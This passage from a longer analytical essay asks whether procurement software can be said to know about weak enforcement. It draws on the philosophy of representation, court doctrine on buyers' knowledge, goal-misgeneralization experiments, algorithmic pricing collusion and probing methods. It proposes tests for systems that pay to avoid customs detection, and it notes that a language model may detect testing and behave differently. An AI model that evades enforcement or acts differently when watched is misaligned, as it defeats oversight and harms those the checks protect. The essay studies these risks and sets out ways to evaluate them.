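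The two approaches give different answers if the firm selects for something other than price. Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to make this point against Millikan. A mutation lets some kimu detect red, which they enjoy, so each morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's inner state represents an area with fewer snorf, although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one. Pietroski replies that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach them.

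A firm could accidentally produce a program like a kimu. Suppose it runs fifty purchasing programs and retires any whose shipments customs officers seize. One surviving program happens to favor goods stamped by a port that has hardly any inspectors. Millikan's theory implies that the program's state represents a lack of inspection. Yet the program has never received any information about inspection, and it would favor the stamp just as much if the port hired a hundred inspectors. We can predict its behavior more safely if we say that it represents the stamp.

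Millikan reasonably replies that nutrition is invisible, so if a state could represent only its causes, a tortoise could never think that there is food in some direction. Enforcement is also invisible, and any system that represents it has to do so through visible signs such as fines. A workable standard must therefore allow a system to represent enforcement through these signs without counting every response to a sign as knowledge.

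Dretske considered bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which pull them down toward oxygen-free sediment. The magnets are their only way of finding it, so nothing determines whether they detect a lack of oxygen or just magnetic north. He proposed that a creature represents the distant thing if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearby signs could be what it represents instead. A price reader can detect only price, and in only one way. A proxy learner can add new features, but it keeps them only if they predict price. An enforcement modeler can estimate a province's enforcement from fines, seizures and prices, and if its developers gave it the number of inspectors on the payroll, it could learn to use that too.

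Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list of signs is finite for each creature after all. The objection also applies to software whose developers stop training it before release. Dretske later accepted that a state can have content without meeting the requirement, and kept it only for content that explains behavior. The number of signs still seems useful as a matter of degree, because a state that responds to five independent signs of enforcement is harder to redescribe as a response to something else than a state that responds to one.

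*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a paper on the frog problem, describes a consensus that none of the solutions proposed so far is convincing. The philosopher Shea also gives a reason to be careful with the phrase "only uses a correlation." On his account, representations are internal states with exploitable relations to the world, which a system uses to perform some task, and correlation is one such relation. Using a correlation can therefore be what representing consists in, and the useful question is which correlation the system exploits. The price reader doesn't exploit the one between price and enforcement, because it would find the lowest of twenty quotes just as reliably if that correlation vanished.

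### Three conditions for a neural network

Engineers often call any internal state of a neural network a "representation." Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, wants the stronger sense that philosophers of cognitive science use, in which a representation helps explain why a system succeeds or fails. She divides the network into an earlier part, which turns an input into a list of numbers called activations, and a later part, which turns the activations into an output. The activations represent a property of the inputs if they meet three conditions:

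- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

The third condition makes it possible to explain failures. Suppose a language model wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something in the model can stand for "verb" even when the word isn't one, causing the later part to treat the word as a verb. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks that different theories can adapt, but adds that engineers could in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient.

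A price reader has no activations, but the same questions apply to the price in its memory. The price carries information about enforcement, as the 0.32 bits showed. Surprisingly, it also seems to meet the second condition. Suppose an engineer subtracts the part due to enforcement from every quote, and the program ranks the suppliers by what remains. In the earlier model, the supplier it then picks charges about 85.0 on average, compared with 81.3 before. Removing the information about enforcement makes the program worse at its task, so in a sense the program was using it.

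The program is better described as using the price, which depends partly on enforcement. The third condition shows why. A price reader that buys from a well-inspected plant next to a dam has made no mistake, because the order was correct by its own measure and no later step treats the plant as uninspected. A proxy learner may shortlist a plant with thin paperwork that turns out to be expensive, but that is a mistake about price. An enforcement modeler can be wrong about enforcement even if its price forecast is accurate. For example, if a province loses a year of records, the modeler may conclude from the missing fines that nobody inspects there, and expect no seizures just before a wave of them.

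Two later papers omit the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own, so a test for representation need not mention error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the condition redundant for its purposes, because its standards already require accuracy and use. The condition may be unnecessary in the cases these papers consider. But when one number mixes two properties, as a price does, information and use alone don't show which of the two the system represents. We can tell by asking what the system could be wrong about.

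### Predicting what the system will do

Daniel Dennett holds that ascribing beliefs and knowledge to a system is justified when this predicts its behavior better than rival descriptions do. This doesn't require looking inside the system. A chess player facing a computer does well to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, whatever its circuits are like.

The price reader always takes the lowest quote, so its choices can be predicted perfectly from the quotes alone. Predicting that it will choose the less inspected plant is less accurate. If two suppliers are drawn at random from the earlier model, the one with weaker enforcement has the lower quote about 70% of the time, so that prediction is right only that often.

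An investigator who has a map of inspection offices and a list of orders, but not the price quotes, may find no better description of the program than "it knows where the inspectors are", which predicts the orders better than chance. It would be odd if the program stopped knowing this as soon as someone found the price file. The description should therefore be compared with the best one there is, even if the investigator hasn't thought of it. The comparison should also cover more than past orders, because all three systems may have placed the same ones. We should say the program "knows about enforcement" only if that description correctly predicts its orders when low prices and weak enforcement don't coincide.

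### What courts infer from a low price

Courts have long had to decide whether someone who bought cheaply knew that something was wrong. The classic cases concern stolen goods. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Werner* (1947), a truck driver offered a New York dealer named Werner several cases of razor blades for a little over $4.50 a thousand. The British government had agreed to pay the manufacturer $12 a thousand for them. Werner asked whether the blades were stolen, accepted the driver's assurance that they were an overshipment, and resold them to a wholesaler for $5.75 a thousand.

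Judge Learned Hand called a low price "one of the most telling indices of guilt" because thieves are in no position to bargain and have to get rid of the goods quickly. A fair price suggests innocence, since few people would risk buying stolen goods with little to gain. Hand also wrote that receivers almost never know of a theft in the sense that they could testify to it, and that it is enough if they inferred it from the circumstances.

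The court nevertheless reversed both convictions, because the trial judge had excluded expert testimony on what the blades were worth. If the jury had believed the market value was only $6, Werner's $4.50 might have looked like an ordinary bargain. A price is suspicious only when compared with a normal one. NMOneSource's *Receiving stolen property; dealers; statutory presumptions on knowledge or belief*, a New Mexico jury instruction, makes this comparison explicit by allowing jurors to infer a dealer's guilty knowledge if the dealer paid a price that "he knew was far below" market value.

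Even a very low price is seldom the only evidence that someone knew goods were stolen. In the Louisiana Supreme Court's *State of Louisiana v. Ronnie Chester* (1997), the accused had sold about $800 worth of tools for $30. The court upheld the finding that he knew they were stolen, but it also relied on his having sold them in the middle of the night, within hours of the theft, without volunteering where he got them.

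The best-known U.S. Supreme Court case on such inferences, *Barnes v. United States* (1973), concerns possession rather than price. A man had deposited four stolen Treasury checks in an account under a false name. He said he got them from door-to-door furniture salespeople, none of whom he could identify. The Court held that the jury could infer from his unexplained possession that he knew the checks were stolen, because "common sense and experience" supported the inference.

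Two earlier decisions that the Court reviewed in *Barnes* are closer to the solvent buyer's case, because they concern knowledge of where goods come from. In *Leary* (1969), the Court rejected the inference that someone who possessed marijuana knew it was imported, because some marijuana was grown in the United States and users were unlikely to know where theirs came from. In *Turner* (1970), it accepted the same inference for heroin but rejected it for cocaine. The conduct was much the same each time, but the drugs differed in their supply and in what people who handled them could be expected to know about it.

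A buyer needs to know more than the price to judge how likely it is that goods are stolen. Suppose that 1% of the goods offered to a dealer are stolen, that thieves ask less than half the normal price 80% of the time, and that honest sellers do so 2% of the time. An offer at less than half price then has a 29% chance of being stolen. If honest sellers ask that little 20% of the time, as they might in a glut like the one in polysilicon, the chance falls to 4%. The offer is the same in both cases, so the buyer has to know the other figures, at least roughly, from experience.

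Ordinary buyers know that thieves are in a hurry to sell and that strangers rarely sell good tools at a tenth of their value, and jurors can assume that the accused knows this too. That assumption makes the inference reasonable for Werner, but it is false of the program. A price reader can compute how far the lowest of twenty quotes is below the average, but it has no information about why anyone sells cheaply. The person who reviewed the solvent orders and thought "it must know" made the same inference as a juror, but about a buyer that lacks the common sense jurors can assume.

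Some courts ask what the buyer should have realized. The Georgia Court of Appeals (1987) considered a man who had paid $2,300 for three vehicles worth more than $35,000. The statute covered anyone who "knows or should know," so the court asked whether the circumstances would have made an ordinary prudent person suspicious. Hand had rejected that test in *Werner*, except as evidence of what the accused actually thought. Under the Georgia test, a court would find that a price reader should have known, although it had no way to suspect anything. That finding makes more sense as a criticism of the people who deployed the program.

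The doctrine of willful blindness also applies more naturally to those people. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case, a Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer from a model made for a foreign market, which carried no US patent markings. It did not tell the attorney who searched for patents that the design was a copy. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a willfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must deliberately act to avoid learning of it. Indifference to a known risk is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the Court had not previously held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and that the ruling could affect all federal criminal cases in which knowledge is at issue.

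A price reader meets neither requirement. It has no belief about how its suppliers operate, and it lacks information about them because nobody gave it any. But a manager who strongly suspects that the cheap plants skip ventilation, and has their addresses deleted from the data so that nobody can check, might meet both. A manager who never thought about it would not, because negligence falls short of willful blindness.

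### The working standard

The most useful standard for judging how far a system could go toward evasion is whether it can use information about enforcement separately from price. The system must be able to distinguish between two suppliers that charge the same price but face different enforcement, and to apply that distinction to some question other than which supplier is cheaper.

Suppose that two plants both quote 85, one because no inspector ever visits and the other because a dam next door supplies cheap power. Someone asks which plant's shipments customs officers are more likely to seize for safety violations. A price reader can't tell, because the quotes are equal. An enforcement modeler can identify the plant that breaks the rules and consider how strict customs officers are on the route. If the government then subsidizes the plant near the dam until it quotes 70, the modeler's estimate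 of enforcement there should not change.

The proxy learner shows why both abilities matter. It may well score the two plants differently even at the same price, because only one has thin paperwork, so in a sense it distinguishes them. But the score only forecasts price, and the program doesn't use the difference once both quotes have arrived. If its developers retrained it on records of seizures, it might learn to predict seizures from the same features. It would then be closer to being an enforcement modeler, and the standard allows for such intermediate cases.

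The standard concerns what a system can do, regardless of what it is doing now. A clerk who spent ten years as a labor inspector and now has orders to take the lowest quote still knows about enforcement, and a language model doing the same job may know about it too. The standard is also modest, because a program could meet it by estimating the chance of a fine in every province without knowing that inspectors are people, that they take bribes or that they can be misled. Meeting it shows that a system has one piece of the knowledge about institutions that evasion would require.

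## Testing the system by separating price from enforcement

Past orders can't show whether a program meets the working standard, because low prices and weak enforcement usually occurred together in the market. The firm can separate them by running a copy of its purchasing program on invented suppliers and quotes. In each test, the testers change one input and record what the program orders.

### Four tests

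The testers first change the suppliers' price quotes while keeping their origin, size and paperwork the same. A small plant with thin paperwork now quotes 95, and a large, well-documented plant quotes 80. A price reader orders from the large plant. An enforcement modeler does too, because that plant is both cheaper and less risky. A proxy learner may never ask the large plant for a quote, because it still puts small plants with thin paperwork at the top of its shortlist. The test can therefore expose a proxy learner, but it can't distinguish a price reader from an enforcement modeler.

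The test is more informative if the program also reports estimates, such as how likely customs officers are to seize a shipment. A program that models enforcement has good reason to suspect weak enforcement when a quote drops to 70 without explanation, because in the earlier model a quote 30 below the average lowers the best estimate of enforcement by 1.8 standard deviations. A notice that a subsidy caused the drop should remove the suspicion.

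In the equal-price test, the testers set every supplier's quote at 85 and offer the program pairs of plants that differ in enforcement. A price reader has no basis for choosing between them. A proxy learner still favors the plant with less paperwork, though perhaps only when drawing up its shortlist. An enforcement modeler favors the well-inspected plant if its instructions count seizures and fines as costs.

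A program that chooses uninspected plants even at equal prices is probably following features that used to go with low quotes, not seeking out weak enforcement because it understands it. A buyer gains from weak enforcement through the price, so when both plants quote 85, the buyer gains nothing from the missing inspectors and still bears the risk of a seizure. A cost minimizer that understood this would choose the well-inspected plant. This reasoning fails if the uninspected plant offers the buyer something else, such as faster delivery or a willingness to sign a false customs form, so the testers need to keep such things equal.

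The testers can also measure how strong the preference is. Suppose a seizure costs the firm 50, in the same units as the quotes, and customs officers seize 8% of shipments from the uninspected plant and 1% from the inspected one. The expected losses are 4.0 and 0.5, so an enforcement modeler should buy from the inspected plant unless the other plant's quote is more than 3.5 lower. The testers can lower the uninspected plant's quote step by step and note where the program switches. If they then double the cost of a seizure, an enforcement modeler's switching point should rise from 3.5 to 7, while a proxy learner's should stay the same.

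The crackdown test leaves today's quotes unchanged but gives the program news about future enforcement. A solvent plant in a province with no labor inspectors quotes 85, and an inspected plant quotes 88. The labor ministry announces that it will station inspectors in the first plant's province in six months. The firm wants a three-year contract that lets the supplier pass on any new costs. If the inspectors raise enforcement there by one standard deviation, which adds 6 to the price in the earlier model, the first plant's price rises to 91 after six months and averages 90 over the contract, 2 more than the inspected plant's. Leaving seizures aside, an enforcement modeler should choose the inspected plant for the three-year contract but the uninspected one if the firm only needs solvent for this month. A price reader and a proxy learner choose the plant that quotes 85 in both cases.

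A system that reads only prices is bound to fail this test because it has no input for the announcement. A language model can read the announcement, so its failure would be more informative.

The last test offers the program a more expensive option whose only benefit is a lower chance of detection. For example, a freight company might offer to route shipments through a port where customs officers open fewer crates, for an extra 2 per order, with the same travel time and insurance. A price reader rejects the offer because it costs more. A proxy learner also rejects it, unless the port appeared alongside low prices in past records. Testers can rule out that exception by inventing a port. An enforcement modeler may accept if its predicted savings from fewer seizures exceed the fee.

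Accepting is the first result in the series that looks like deliberate evasion. To confirm it, the testers can set the cost of a seizure to zero. A system that was paying to avoid seizures should then stop paying. Refusing shows much less, since a system may understand what the port offers and still refuse because its instructions forbid it, or because nobody included seizures in the costs it has to minimize.

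| Test | Price reader | Proxy learner | Enforcement modeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed price: same suppliers, new quotes | Takes the lowest quote | May stay with suppliers that look cheap | Takes the lowest quote unless the added risk outweighs the saving |
| Equal price: same quotes, different enforcement | No preference | Prefers the plant that looks weakly enforced | Prefers the well-inspected plant if seizures or fines would cost it |
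| Crackdown: future inspections, today's quotes, a long contract | Signs with today's cheapest | Signs with the plant that looks cheap | Signs with the plant that will be cheaper over the whole contract |
| Concealment: a higher price for a lower chance of detection | Refuses | Refuses, unless the option looks like a cheap one | May accept if the losses avoided exceed the extra cost |

### How many choices the equal-price test needs

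A price reader has no preference about inspection, but it picks the less inspected plant in about 70% of random supplier pairs from the earlier model. Equalizing the quotes should bring this down to 50%. If the program being tested still picks the less inspected plant near 70% of the time, it is using something other than price. The testers need enough choices to tell 70% from 50%.

Suppose they accept a 5% risk of finding a preference in either direction where there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a preference of 70% if it exists. The usual approximation for the number of choices is

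n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47.

With 47 choices, the testers would conclude that the program has a preference if it picked the less inspected plant at least 31 times or at most 16 times. Weaker preferences take many more choices to detect, about 194 for a preference of 60%.

The formula assumes that the choices are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate when testing software. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, the testers learn no more from offering it the same pair 47 times than from offering it once. Changing the plants but always using the same two provinces helps only a little, because the program may favor one province's name. Suppose the testers use ten pairs of plants from each pair of provinces, and the choices within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.5. They then need 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as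 many choices, or about 260, spread over 26 pairs of provinces.

### A coin at the end of the level

AI researchers have used the same kind of test on programs that play video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that just went right earned as much as one that looked for the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still skillfully reached the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

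The agents might have learned to find the wall rather than to go right, because the coin had always lain next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that agents could walk through. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right. But the part of the system that estimates how promising a situation is gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of one system had learned different proxies. The same could happen in purchasing software if one component draws up the shortlist and another ranks the quotes.

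An agent running to the right hits some coins by accident, so a simple count of coins would have been misleading. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would collect the coin if the coin were invisible. In the follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The solvent tests need a baseline too, since a program can pick many well-inspected plants just because the list contains more of them.

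Another experiment in the series comes closer to the equal-price test. Agents earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped. When Langosco and colleagues gave the trained agents twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless. A proxy learner that favors thin paperwork at equal prices does something similar, since thin paperwork was useful only as a sign of a low quote.

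When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going to the coin in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. But the amount of variety an agent needs depends on the task. In a maze with cheese as the reward, agents kept heading for the upper right corner unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large area in training. A few odd orders in a firm's records, such as expensive ones from uninspected plants, may or may not be enough to change what a proxy learner learns. The firm can't tell from the general character of the training data, so it has to test its own program.

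The phrase "wrong goal" needs some care, because going right worked well in the agents' training. In one version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Color had been as good a guide as shape in training, so the result shows that the agent was using color, but not that it had misunderstood anything. They also proposed a formal definition that compares how well an agent's path fits some goal with how well it fits a mechanical rule, but they concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical outside very small environments.

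### Forced price cuts

Economists have used a similar intervention on programs that set prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two programs sell competing products in a simulated market. Both used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. The situation here was the pair of prices from the previous period, and each program could choose among 15 prices, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated only the entry it had just used:

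new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

α is how fast each program learns, and δ, set to 0.95, is how much weight it gives the future. The programs chose prices at random at first and did so less often over time.

After hundreds of thousands of periods, the programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. Their profits reached between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 0 is the profit under competition and 1 is the profit of a monopoly. Each program may have learned that its rival would respond to a price cut by cutting its own price, or the programs may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Many economists call high prices collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains them, so the prices alone did not show whether these programs had colluded.

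Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period and let the other respond as it had learned to. The rival cut its price too, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first lost money by doing so. The programs also earned less when punishment could not work. Without any memory of past prices, they earned only slightly more than under competition, and at a δ of 0.35 their score fell to 0.16.

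Critics disputed the inference from the pattern to the strategy. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined a version with only two prices, simple enough to analyze in detail, and showed that strategies without reward and punishment can produce the same drop and return. In the version of the paper that *Management Science* accepted, they grant that Q-learning can find collusive strategies, but only on timescales too long to matter to a firm. They also point out that both competitors must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, which in practice might require an explicit agreement.

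Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, defended their reading by separating "genuine" collusion, which depends on punishment, from "spurious" collusion, in which the programs miss a chance to earn more. They traced many of the spurious cases to how the programs explore. If every value in the table starts out far too high, a program tries each action until it earns less than that value predicted, and two such programs can settle on high prices even without memory, which they would need to punish each other. Programs that explored at random priced competitively without memory. When they had memory and put enough weight on the future, they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit, and a forced price cut again led to a price war.

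Two other economists, Epivent and Lambin, had noticed that the programs also start a price war after a rival raises its price, which did not fit so well. Calvano and colleagues replied that some textbook strategies for collusion do this too, but they called it puzzling that programs learn it by trial and error.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, offer an explanation. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs and then turned learning off. As in the original result, the rival cut its price after a forced cut in 1,013 pairs, but it also cut its price after a forced increase in 960. In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 possible situations eventually led back to the same prices or cycle of prices, so the programs would have returned there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign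 that the programs had learned to resume cooperation.

A return to the old prices is weak evidence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled tables with random numbers and found that these untrained programs went back to exactly the same prices 70.4% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the trained ones. They also paired each trained program with an opponent that cooperates until someone undercuts it and then charges the competitive price forever. Of the 2,048 programs, 77% undercut this opponent within four periods. Learning had not produced a punishment rule, even though the table was large enough to hold one, as they showed by writing two such rules into it by hand, both of which worked.

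Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then checked whether undercutting would have been profitable. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best possible plan against the same rival, with deviations allowed over many periods, raised profits by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stayed high because the programs had stopped experimenting and never tried such plans. When they matched programs from different pairs, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

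Not all of these results count equally against the original reading. A program that punishes every departure from the agreed price would also react to price increases, so that reaction is inconclusive by itself. The 17.5% comes from an exact calculation that a real competitor would be unlikely to make, and it fell to 10.4% in five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained under a stopping rule like the original one. The explanation that the programs merely drift back to the agreed price also doesn't fully answer an argument from Calvano and colleagues. After a small forced cut, both programs went on to price below the cut, which is odd if they were only drifting back. Still, a program that uses a table with a separate entry for each situation can return to the agreed price indirectly without any plan to do so.

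Other recent work is divided in the same way. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically how Q-learning firms can lock in high prices once they stop experimenting, and calls this outcome spurious. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive strategies that are best responses to each other, though only in some runs, and that they learn them much faster than Q-learning does. The evidence that these simple Q-learning programs understood punishment therefore looks weak, but we can infer little from this about what more capable systems can learn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their claims to tabular Q-learning in one simulated market.

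The distinction matters for prediction. If two particular programs have settled into a pattern of high prices, a new competitor can disrupt it, at least until the programs relearn. A program that had learned to punish undercutting could use that strategy in its next market. Some economists doubt that the distinction matters for consumers. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites the argument that high prices do the harm, whatever strategy produces them.

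The dispute suggests three additions to the solvent tests. The first is to reverse the crackdown by announcing new inspections in the province that already has many inspectors. A program that models enforcement should then stay with the cheap plant, while one that merely responds to the word "crackdown" would switch to a well-documented plant. The second is to run an untrained copy of the program to see which results occur without learning. The third is to include suppliers and provinces that the program has never dealt with, because a habit formed around twenty familiar plants may look like a general understanding of enforcement if the program is tested only on those plants.

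### How a program can pass for the wrong reason

Even with these additions, a program can give the right answers without using enforcement. This probably happens most often because some detail of the test gives away the answer. If the testers always list the well-inspected plant first, a program that breaks ties by taking the first entry will seem to select for strict enforcement. Shuffling the list removes this cue. Twenty quotes of exactly 85 also look suspicious, and a capable language model may detect that it is being tested and answer differently than it would in real use. Adding a few random cents to each quote makes the list look more natural. It also breaks the ties, so a program that compares only prices will still pick each type of plant about half the time over many pairs.

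Real place names can also leak information. A language model was probably trained on news reports about particular regions, and may avoid one because its name appeared in articles about forced labor. That is a kind of knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model can work out the consequences of inspection somewhere new. A better test uses invented provinces with stated numbers of inspectors, visits and fines.

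A memorized rule is harder to detect. If the firm's purchasing manual says to prefer certified suppliers, a program that learned this from the manual or from past orders will choose the well-inspected plant at equal prices, just as a program that models enforcement would. The testers can tell the two apart by changing the consequences. If seizures no longer cost the firm anything, a program that models enforcement should no longer prefer the certified plant, but one that follows the rule still will. The testers can also give a plant that no inspector has visited a certificate and a long record of seizures. A program that follows the rule will buy there, but one that models enforcement should be less likely to.

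Language models may also have memorized that stricter inspection raises costs, since many texts say so. A model can then repeat this about a crackdown without using it to choose a supplier. Testers should therefore score the model's orders rather than its explanation, and vary when the crackdown starts. If the inspectors arrive one month before a three-year contract ends, they barely affect the contract's average cost, and the plant that quotes 85 is the right choice again. A model that has learned only that crackdowns are bad for uninspected plants will get this wrong.

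The testers may also use too few kinds of enforcement. If every example involves labor inspectors, a program can pass by responding to the number of inspectors, much as the CoinRun agents passed in training by going right. The examples should include customs seizures, canceled permits and large fines that follow rare visits. They should also include places where enforcement doesn't match the law, such as a province with a strict new statute and no budget for inspections. In the crackdown test, the ministry could announce a tougher limit on solvent in wastewater and dismiss half of its inspectors on the same day. An enforcement modeler should then expect prices there to stay about the same or even fall, while a program that has learned to react to the text of the law will expect them to rise.

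## Examining what the system has stored and how it learns a new task

A program can pass the choice tests for the wrong reason, so the firm may also want to look at what the program contains. This is easy if the purchasing software is a linear program, a list of costs and constraints that anyone can read and from which a standard algorithm computes the cheapest plan.

### What a linear program contains

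Suppose the firm needs 100 tons of solvent. An uninspected plant charges 80 a ton, an inspected plant charges 90, and company policy requires at least 40 tons from inspected plants. The cheapest plan is to buy 60 tons from the uninspected plant and 40 from the inspected one, which costs 8,400. The algorithm also computes a shadow price for each constraint, which is what the firm would save by relaxing that constraint by one unit. If the policy required only 39 tons, the firm could buy one more ton at 80 instead of 90, so the shadow price of the policy is 10 a ton.

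The program puts a value on loosening a rule, which looks a little like knowledge about institutions, but it does the same for a physical limit. If the firm dropped the policy and the uninspected plant's reactor could make only 60 tons, the plan and its cost would stay the same, and an extra ton of reactor capacity would again be worth 10. The program treats a company policy, a statute and the size of a reactor alike, as limits on a sum. None of its numbers describe who would notice if the firm broke a limit, or what would happen then.

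A linear program contains information about enforcement only if someone puts it there. An engineer could increase the uninspected plant's cost by 4.0, the expected seizure loss from the equal-price test. A reviewer would find this loss if the engineer had entered it in its own column, but would see only a slightly higher price if the engineer had typed 84 in place of 80.

### Probing for enforcement

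Neural networks store what they have learned in millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers often look for a property using a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the network's activations. To look for enforcement, the testers would run the purchasing model on descriptions of 1,000 plants that they know to be inspected or uninspected, and record the activations. They would then train a probe on 800 of the plants to tell the two groups apart. If the probe classifies most of the other 200 correctly, enforcement is decodable from the activations.

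Being able to decode weak enforcement from a network's activations is little evidence that the network knows about institutions. In the earlier price model, guessing "weak enforcement" whenever a quote is below 100 is right about 70% of the time, so a probe could reach 70% accuracy on a network that only copies the price. Testing only plants with equal quotes prevents the probe from relying on price, but the activations may still record thin paperwork, which is also correlated with weak enforcement. Even if the activations do encode enforcement itself, a network can carry information that has no effect on its output.

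The probe may also have learned the answers itself. If the same twenty plants appear in both training and testing, a flexible probe can memorize which of them are inspected. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for this in probes that look for grammar in language models. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that such a probe may simply learn that "walk" is a verb, without using any grammatical information from the model. A control task therefore assigns each word a random part of speech, and researchers train the same kind of probe to predict these random labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

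For enforcement, the testers would flip a coin for each plant to label all its orders "inspected" or "uninspected". If a probe scores 92% on the real labels and 88% on the random ones, it has probably memorized the plants. If it scores only 55% on the random labels, more of its accuracy comes from the activations than from memorization. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy when predicting parts of speech, so a simple probe is the better one to start with.

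Low selectivity is not conclusive either. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe predicted randomly assigned parts of speech correctly 74.48% of the time, only 19.80 points less often than the real ones, although another test had suggested that the probe was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot help with random labels. If activations identify a word, or a supplier, a probe can easily look up any label attached to it.

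In the solvent market, the testers can also check whether a probe uses only the price by shuffling the enforcement labels among plants with the same quote. If it does, it will do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same kind of control with probes that predict whether copying a language model's internal state into another run will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

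To find out whether the network uses the information, the testers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Suppose two plants both quote 85, and the model estimates the risk of a seizure at 8% for the uninspected plant and 1% for the inspected one. The testers run the model on the inspected plant but replace the activations that seem to encode enforcement with those from its run on the uninspected plant. If the estimate rises toward 8%, the model was using those activations. If the estimate stays the same, the information was probably unused at that point in the network, or the model has another copy of it elsewhere.

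Such an edit tests use, the second of Harding's conditions. It also creates the kind of error her third condition requires, because the altered activations misrepresent the plant. But an edit can easily change more than the testers intended. If the copied activations also encode thin paperwork, the seizure estimate may rise for that reason. The testers should also copy activations between plants that differ only in their paperwork, and make random changes of the same size to the activations.

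### Orbits without gravity

Another approach is to see what a model learns easily. A few examples never determine how to extend a pattern, so every learning system must tend toward some extensions over others. These tendencies are its inductive bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use a model's inductive bias to test whether it has learned a particular world model, meaning an account of the states its environment can be in and how those states determine what happens.

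Their example is planetary motion. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force, and his laws also apply to problems other than orbits. If a neural network that predicts orbits has found something like Newton's laws, it should need only a few examples to learn other quantities that depend on those laws.

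The test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, requires them to specify the world model in advance. In the board game Othello, for instance, the network sees sequences of moves, and the state is the resulting board. Different sequences can lead to the same board. The probe then works as follows:

1. Give each state a random output, 0 or 1.
2. Build a small dataset of 100 examples that follow this assignment, and train a copy of the network on it.
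3. Record the copy's predictions for new inputs.
4. Repeat with fresh random outputs, for 100 datasets in all.

A small dataset leaves the outputs of some states open, so there is no single correct way to continue. Vafa and colleagues therefore look at which inputs receive the same prediction:

respecting states = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

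Both measures are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that always predicts 1 respects states perfectly without distinguishing any of them.

Vafa and colleagues first trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million Othello games. Its preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time. But after further training on small datasets, it scored only 0.703 for respecting boards and 0.624 for distinguishing them. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843 after the same small datasets, so learning the game had not made the network more inclined to extrapolate by board.

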